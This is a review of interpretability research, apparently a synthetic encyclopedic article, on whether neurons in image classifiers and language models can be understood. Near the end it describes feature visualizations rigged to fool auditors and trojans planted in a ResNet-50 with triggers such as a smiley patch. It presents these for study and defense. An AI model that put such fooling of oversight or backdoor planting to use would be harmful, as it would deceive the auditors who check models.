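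Gao reports that Cammarata also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, and found that the autoencoder features responded several times more broadly. Gao suggests that many supposedly hidden features may be products of the autoencoder. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a real feature can respond to a wide range of pictures, as an edge detector does. Nor would flaws in the autoencoder's features prove that each neuron represents only one feature. A more useful comparison would give people descriptions of both neurons and autoencoder features, and test which descriptions better help them predict activations on the same new pictures.

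### Replies to the essay

Several researchers have criticized the essay, mainly for what it implies about large language models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of a field that understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much.

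"Hunch" fairly describes the step from one image classifier to neural networks in general, but it is less fair to the work on InceptionV1, which makes specific claims about a public network that other people can check. Hilton's figure is compatible with a high share of readable neurons, because someone could name every neuron in a network and still not know how the millions of connections between them produce an answer.

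Cammarata has accepted that people have taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The last point bears on the dispute over packing because superposition is a claim about combinations. A layer could have a thousand neurons with sensible names and still represent more features through combinations of those neurons.

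### The return to neurons in language models

More evidence for studying neurons directly came from language models in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" to answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer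 of a Gospel, so a neuron can have the same effect for two unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Researchers could study 4e:55 the same way, by checking whether later layers use its responses to cats and cars for the same purpose.

These results may not carry over to InceptionV1. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 language models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), though these make up a smaller share of the model's neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about 20-fold, so explaining a single prediction may still involve a great many readable neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers pack features into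 the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output) and not into the neurons inside the blocks, because the stream needs compression more and packing features everywhere would cause too much interference. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so the same channels have to compute features and carry them forward. If Linsefors is right, readable neurons in a modern image model with residual connections might mean that the features are packed into its residual stream instead.

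## Do explanations help people predict the classifier?

Cammarata's estimate that 99% to 100% of the neurons in a retrained last layer are readable is a judgment about how clear they look. Research on dictionary features often relies on similar judgments. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualizations of each feature and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. Someone can answer "Yes" because they see cats in nine pictures and still be wrong about when the feature responds.

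In a stricter test, people study an explanation and predict something about the network, then researchers run the network to check whether they were right. This test works equally well for neurons, dictionary features and heatmaps.

### Choosing the picture that activates a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on channels in the middle of a network. Participants saw pictures that activate a channel of InceptionV1 most strongly, next to pictures that activate it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would activate the channel strongly, which they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

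The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time when their examples were synthesized images from feature visualization, and 92% of the time when they were photographs. They also answered faster and with more confidence when they saw photographs. Without examples, they were close to chance. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and didn't expect them to work better, because synthesized images are supposed to isolate a feature from whatever usually appears with it.

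Photographs may have an advantage because the two new pictures are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how the network handles natural pictures. The advantage also held in a second experiment, where 23 participants who saw only one strongly activating example were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with a synthesized image.

People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between randomly chosen channels and those picked for looking interpretable. This is some evidence that published examples aren't unusually clear, but the task may also have been too easy to separate clear channels from vague ones. Someone who knows only that a channel has something to do with dogs can often choose correctly between two extreme photographs, and the researchers were often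 surprised that participants had found the right one.

### Covering part of a picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task that depends more on knowing which part of the picture matters. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, covering a different part of each with a gray or colored square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should expect a square over the eyes to reduce the activation more than one over the tail.

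| What people saw first | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No examples | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or combined with synthesized images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66–67% |

All the examples helped by about the same small amount. Simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast.

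Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdsourced participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The task was limited, though, because the squares were all 90 pixels wide and couldn't fit every feature closely. People also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Even so, a person who has seen nine strong examples of a typical channel seems to know roughly what kind of picture activates it, but much less about which part of the picture is responsible.

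### Nine networks and weaker activations

Newer networks are more accurate than InceptionV1 and have more neurons, so their neurons might also be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by giving more than 1,900 people the task of choosing between two photographs. The study sampled about 84 units from each of nine networks, including InceptionV1, ResNets, a ConvNeXt, vision transformers and versions of CLIP.

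When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with only small differences between networks. They did no better with larger networks or with networks trained on more pictures. The ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored lower than InceptionV1, the oldest network in the test. Adversarial training produces clearer visualizations and, as expected, it made synthesized images from a ResNet-50 considerably more useful, but photographs were still better.

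The ConvNeXt result gives no sign that a modern design makes neurons clearer throughout a network. It doesn't refute Cammarata's claim that modern designs make neurons readable, because Gao's article names ConvNeXt for its last layer, while this test drew units from many layers.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP version. The examples still showed the strongest activations, but the new photographs came from less extreme parts of the range. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, meaning it activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesized images. It fell further when the strongly activating photograph came from the 95th percentile, and again at the 85th.

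The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes it less likely that a unit does something different at its very highest activations, which would be one possible defense because the examples and the new photographs would then show two separate behaviors. However, a gradual mixture of behaviors could have the same shape. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy to predict at less extreme activations, so a striking set of top pictures is a poor guide to whether the description still applies there.

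Tests that cover weaker activations take people a long time. Chiaburu and colleagues, who had scored descriptions of dictionary items automatically, also ran a study with 21 initial participants. It took people 25 minutes on average, even though it tested only two items, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water, and reduced the activation scores to low, medium and high. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even the easier task of choosing between two photographs would cost about $25,000 to run on all of InceptionV1. Every result here therefore comes from a small sample of units.

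### Neurons compared with dictionary directions

If individual neurons respond to mixtures of features, people should find it easier to predict what activates directions that separate those features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, using 80 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 80 from a VGG-16.

For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They used non-negative matrix factorization to find ten directions that could rebuild those activations. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method learns a dictionary, but neither the directions nor their strengths can be negative, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. From each set of ten, the researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Some participants did the task with the neurons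 and others with the matching directions.

The first experiment revealed a shortcut. If the weakly activating examples all show monkeys, and one of the two new photographs does too, people can reject that photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. In the later experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating examples that showed kinds of objects similar to those in the strongly activating ones.

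| Network and test | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original examples | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar kinds of objects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar kinds of objects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The directions were easier to predict than the neurons in all three experiments. They also became easier to predict in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend, so the advantage grew with depth. The directions affected the logits about as much as the neurons did, which makes it unlikely that they were easier to predict only because they were unimportant.

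This is the best evidence from human participants that separating directions helps in convolutional networks. It supports using dictionaries more than it supports superposition, since neurons can hold mixtures without superposition. The advantage is also smaller than it may look, because people saw only one of the ten directions found for each neuron, and recognizing that one doesn't tell them what else activates the neuron. The neurons were also fairly readable by this measure, since people predicted them correctly about three quarters of the time.

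The choice of units can also change how networks compare. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally easy to predict from neurons, but ResNet-50 was easier to predict from dictionary directions.

### Scoring above chance with uninformative examples

In May 2026, several of the same researchers measured how well people could do on the test by elimination alone (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*). They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to.

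People were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. If the test measured only understanding, they would have been right half the time, and both results are too far above that to be luck.

The two networks therefore have different baselines, and accounting for them reverses an earlier ranking. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Measured against the new baselines, they scored about 23 points above baseline on the ResNet-50 and 26 points above on ViT-B/32.

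The reversal depends on how we correct the scores. If we divide each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible, the two are nearly tied. ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 possible points, or 58%, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4, or 57%. With either correction, the original three-point lead is no evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand, and we should be equally suspicious of small differences elsewhere in this line of research.

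### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants first saw an explanation of one feature, consisting of a synthesized image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps of where it responds in them. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

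To score a click, the researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph. If *p* is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* is the share of pixels below the heatmap's average, the score is

```
0.5 · p / m                          if p is less than m
0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)        otherwise
```

Suppose 60% of the pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel that ranks above 90% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A click on a pixel exactly at the average scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance performance.

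They scored descriptions in two ways. For *plausibility*, they used CLIP to measure how well a description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature scored about 0.19. For *agreement*, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

The study compared six vision transformers. Two learned from ImageNet labels. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with text. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives each model's median scores, with clicks on a scale from 0 to 100.

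| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions. The two tasks ranked the models similarly, although one involved clicking and the other writing.

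People's confidence was misleading. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A set of pictures can strongly suggest a wrong description, or lead people to different descriptions that each of them is sure of. Researchers who ask only whether a feature looks interpretable would miss this, and might well have ranked DINOv2 first.

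These models are transformers, and people saw features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on the last layer of each model and tested the features that mattered most to the predicted label on a fixed set of pictures. The autoencoders explained 71% to 90% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model, only about half the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in it. Using only the matched features barely changed the scores. The results don't show whether the channels of a convolutional network like InceptionV1 are easy to understand.

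### What predicted the scores

The best predictor was a feature's locality, meaning how tightly its heatmaps concentrated on a small part of the picture. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature that responds to one small area gives people something definite to look at, so they don't have to guess what different parts of the picture have in common, as they do with a feature that responds across half of it.

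The scoring doesn't seem to favor local features, even though the same kind of heatmap determines both locality and the score for a click. Random clicks would score lower on local features, because they average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, and *m* is high when a few bright pixels pull the average up. The descriptions, which people wrote without clicking on anything, also showed the same pattern as people's clicks.

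Models also scored higher if they grouped objects into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one set of human similarity judgments, but weaker and not statistically significant on another. Agreeing with people on fine distinctions, such as how similar two butterflies look, didn't predict the scores, and neither did relying on the same parts of a picture as people do.

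Colin and colleagues also found no significant correlation with accuracy on ImageNet or on two other visual tasks, and conclude that what makes a model capable is largely unrelated to what makes its features interpretable. Six models are too few to support such a strong conclusion. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for ImageNet accuracy and from −0.54 to −0.77 for labeling every pixel, so a real trade-off is still possible. DINOv3, which is among the most capable of the six and whose training encourages local features, is the best reason to think any trade-off can be avoided.

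### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can also look convincing because of the picture, even if it depends little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by making heatmaps from a trained network, replacing its weights with random ones, and making the heatmaps again. If a heatmap stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned.

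They randomized Inception v3's layers one after another, starting from the logits. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, produced maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too. It produced the sharper map that showed the stripes and pointed ears of Selvaraju and colleagues' tiger cat, so those details may come more from the photograph than from the classifier.

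Methods that multiply each pixel by its gradient gave a mixed result. In the experiment, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the values no longer matched those from the trained network. An outline can remain because a pixel with value zero gives a product of zero whatever its gradient. For example, if four pixels have values 0, 0, 200 and 200 and random gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −2, the products are 0, 0, 400 and −400. Their absolute values still outline the bright object, although the gradients are meaningless.

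Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as a person might expect from a network that had learned to read digits. Some of the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any learning.

Flaws in a method may not fully explain why it fails the check. A convolutional network with random weights still responds to edges, so an accurate heatmap of it could resemble one of a trained network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats such similarities as possible confounding factors. On tasks designed to remove them, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. Even so, the original result means we can't tell from a good-looking heatmap of an ordinary photograph whether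 the network has learned anything. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passes, but a change that leaves every probability the same can radically alter its map.

### Visualizations unrelated to normal behavior

Feature visualization has a similar weakness. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that their visualizations showed whatever the researchers wanted, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks treated photographs almost exactly as before. In InceptionV1, they gave every neuron in the last layer the visualization of a different class, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 visualizations in one layer nearly identical without losing accuracy.

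Few people have a motive to modify a network this way, although a company might want to hide something from an auditor. The modified networks mainly prove that a visualization can fail to match what a neuron does with photographs. The researchers then looked for signs of this mismatch in ordinary networks. If the visualization for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that visualizations mostly activate different units than photographs do.

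We should expect some difference, because a visualization usually activates its neuron far more strongly than any photograph. But the difference also fits the finding that people learn more from photographs than from synthesized images. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that visualizations are guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, so we would already need to know a lot about a network to be sure of its visualizations. Two channels can have the same strongest possible input and respond differently to everything else.

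They don't recommend abandoning visualizations, and their check could help researchers improve them. For instance, Cammarata's team made new visualizations of neuron 4e:55 by keeping the search closer to how photographs activate the network. Researchers could test whether those images take the same path through the network as photographs of foxes and flames.

### Finding planted faults

The experiments with human participants so far cover one neuron or feature at a time. Even people who score well on them might not understand a decision. Suppose a class depends on 20 features, and a person judges each one correctly 85% of the time. They will get three wrong on average, and the chance of getting all 20 right is about 4%. They also need to know how the features combine. Wong and colleagues came closer to testing this when they had people use five features and their weights to predict which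 photograph would score higher for a class, but the class's score also depended on other features.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people find out why a classifier makes a particular mistake. They planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. A small patch triggered some of them. For example, a smiley face made the classifier label almost any image "bullfrog". A texture or an ordinary object triggered others. The classifier labelled pictures restyled to look like elephant skin "ice cream", and sometimes labelled scenes containing a fork "cicada". Because the researchers knew what caused each fault, they could tell whether an explanation was right.

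They first tried 16 heatmap methods on pictures that contained a patch, and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector. The test favored the methods, because someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have pictures that already contained it.

Next, the researchers tested methods that don't need an example of the fault and instead synthesize images meant to produce the wrong label. People looked at these images and chose the cause of the fault from eight options. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a follow-up contest, reports that people chose correctly 49% of the time with the best method in the original study, compared with 12.5% for guessing. That method uses an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier. A contest entry set a new record with a modified version.

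These results are more encouraging than those for heatmaps, but people had a list of possible causes to choose from, and nobody has such a list for an unknown fault. The contest therefore also included four faults whose causes the organizers kept secret. One made the network label some pictures containing a spoon as "lawn mower". Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training on altered examples tends to create an unusually strong link between one cause and one label. A mistake that comes from many weak features would be much harder to find with these methods.
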